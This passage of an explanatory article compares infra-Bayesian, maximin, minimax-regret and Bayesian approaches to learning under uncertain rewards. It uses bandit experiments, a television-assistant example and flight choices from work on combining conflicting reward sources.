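A second experiment gives weaker support for the claim in the paper's title. One arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism could change both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents did worse in the worst case, but Aryal and colleagues had given them priors concentrated on single corners of the range, and acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with an even prior would also have picked the second arm. They also report that their agents' regret still grows in proportion to time.

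### When the reward is the unknown

In the bandit problems studied by Kosoy and by Kosoy and Pathak, the learner knows the reward function from the start, so it can calculate the reward from the outcome it sees in each round. Kosoy found that seeing only the reward often isn't enough, because simple problems in which each hypothesis only bounds the expected reward tend to have poor guarantees. A learner that sees the outcome but doesn't know its worth is in a different and worse position.

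The television assistant shows why. The woman's answers have the same probabilities under R1, which favours playing on, and R2, which favours switching off, so any learner will behave the same way whichever is right. With the same payoffs as before, the best it can do is play on in three evenings out of eleven and play one more episode in the others. Under either function, it then falls about 4.36 points an evening short of an agent that knew the right one. The shortfall is about 4,364 points after 1,000 evenings and keeps growing at the same rate.

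A designer could include the unknown reward in the credal set and let the adversary choose it. The benchmark then drops to the maximin value, about 4.55 points an evening. The assistant earns this by continuing to play episodes on one evening in eleven and playing one more episode on the rest, so its regret is zero from the first evening. But zero regret here doesn't show that the assistant has learned anything, since it earns the same amount on the last evening as on the first and knows no more about the woman.

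### One member decides everything

Any use of the minimum is open to the objection that the most pessimistic member of the set has all the influence. In the example with three answers, a third group, perhaps of one person, might score the short answer 1 and the other two 0. This group has the lowest score whatever the language model does, so maximin training always produces the short answer. The score of group 1, which contains most of the users, then drops from 5.43 to 2 so that one person can gain a single point.

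Minimax regret handles this case well. The third group can never lose more than 1 point, while each of the other two already loses about 3.56 under their compromise, so adding the third group changes nothing. But a group with very large stakes would dominate minimax regret just as a group with very low scores dominates maximin. The variance penalty in Coste and colleagues' experiments softens the minimum differently, by taking every ensemble member's score into account. The size of the penalty has to be chosen, though many values worked about equally well.

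Infra-Bayesian agents can also average a prior with an unweighted set. In the risky-world experiment, suppose the agent gives weight 1 − w to a prior of 1% and weight w to the worst case. It starts avoiding the higher-reward arm when w passes about 3%, the point at which the equivalent single prior reaches 4%. In this experiment, the mixture therefore behaves like a Bayesian agent with a slightly more pessimistic prior, and w needs as much justification as any prior.

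In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) maximise expected reward instead of the worst case. They consider two learned reward functions that conflict, such as one from what Alice says and one from what she does. At least one must be wrong, so they spread probability over many functions, including those in between. In their example, Alice can fly for $1 in 9 hours, $2 in 5 hours, $6 in 2 hours or $9 in 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest flight but usually buys cheap ones. One function makes an hour nine times as bad as a dollar, and the other does the reverse. Each of the four flights is best for some weighted average of the two, so they want the agent to keep all four flights available and ask her.

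Keeping options open helps only if the agent will learn more. If Alice's answer could never show which of the two reward functions is right, an agent that split its credence evenly between them would buy the $2 flight, and one with a credence of 0.6 in what she says would buy the $6 flight.
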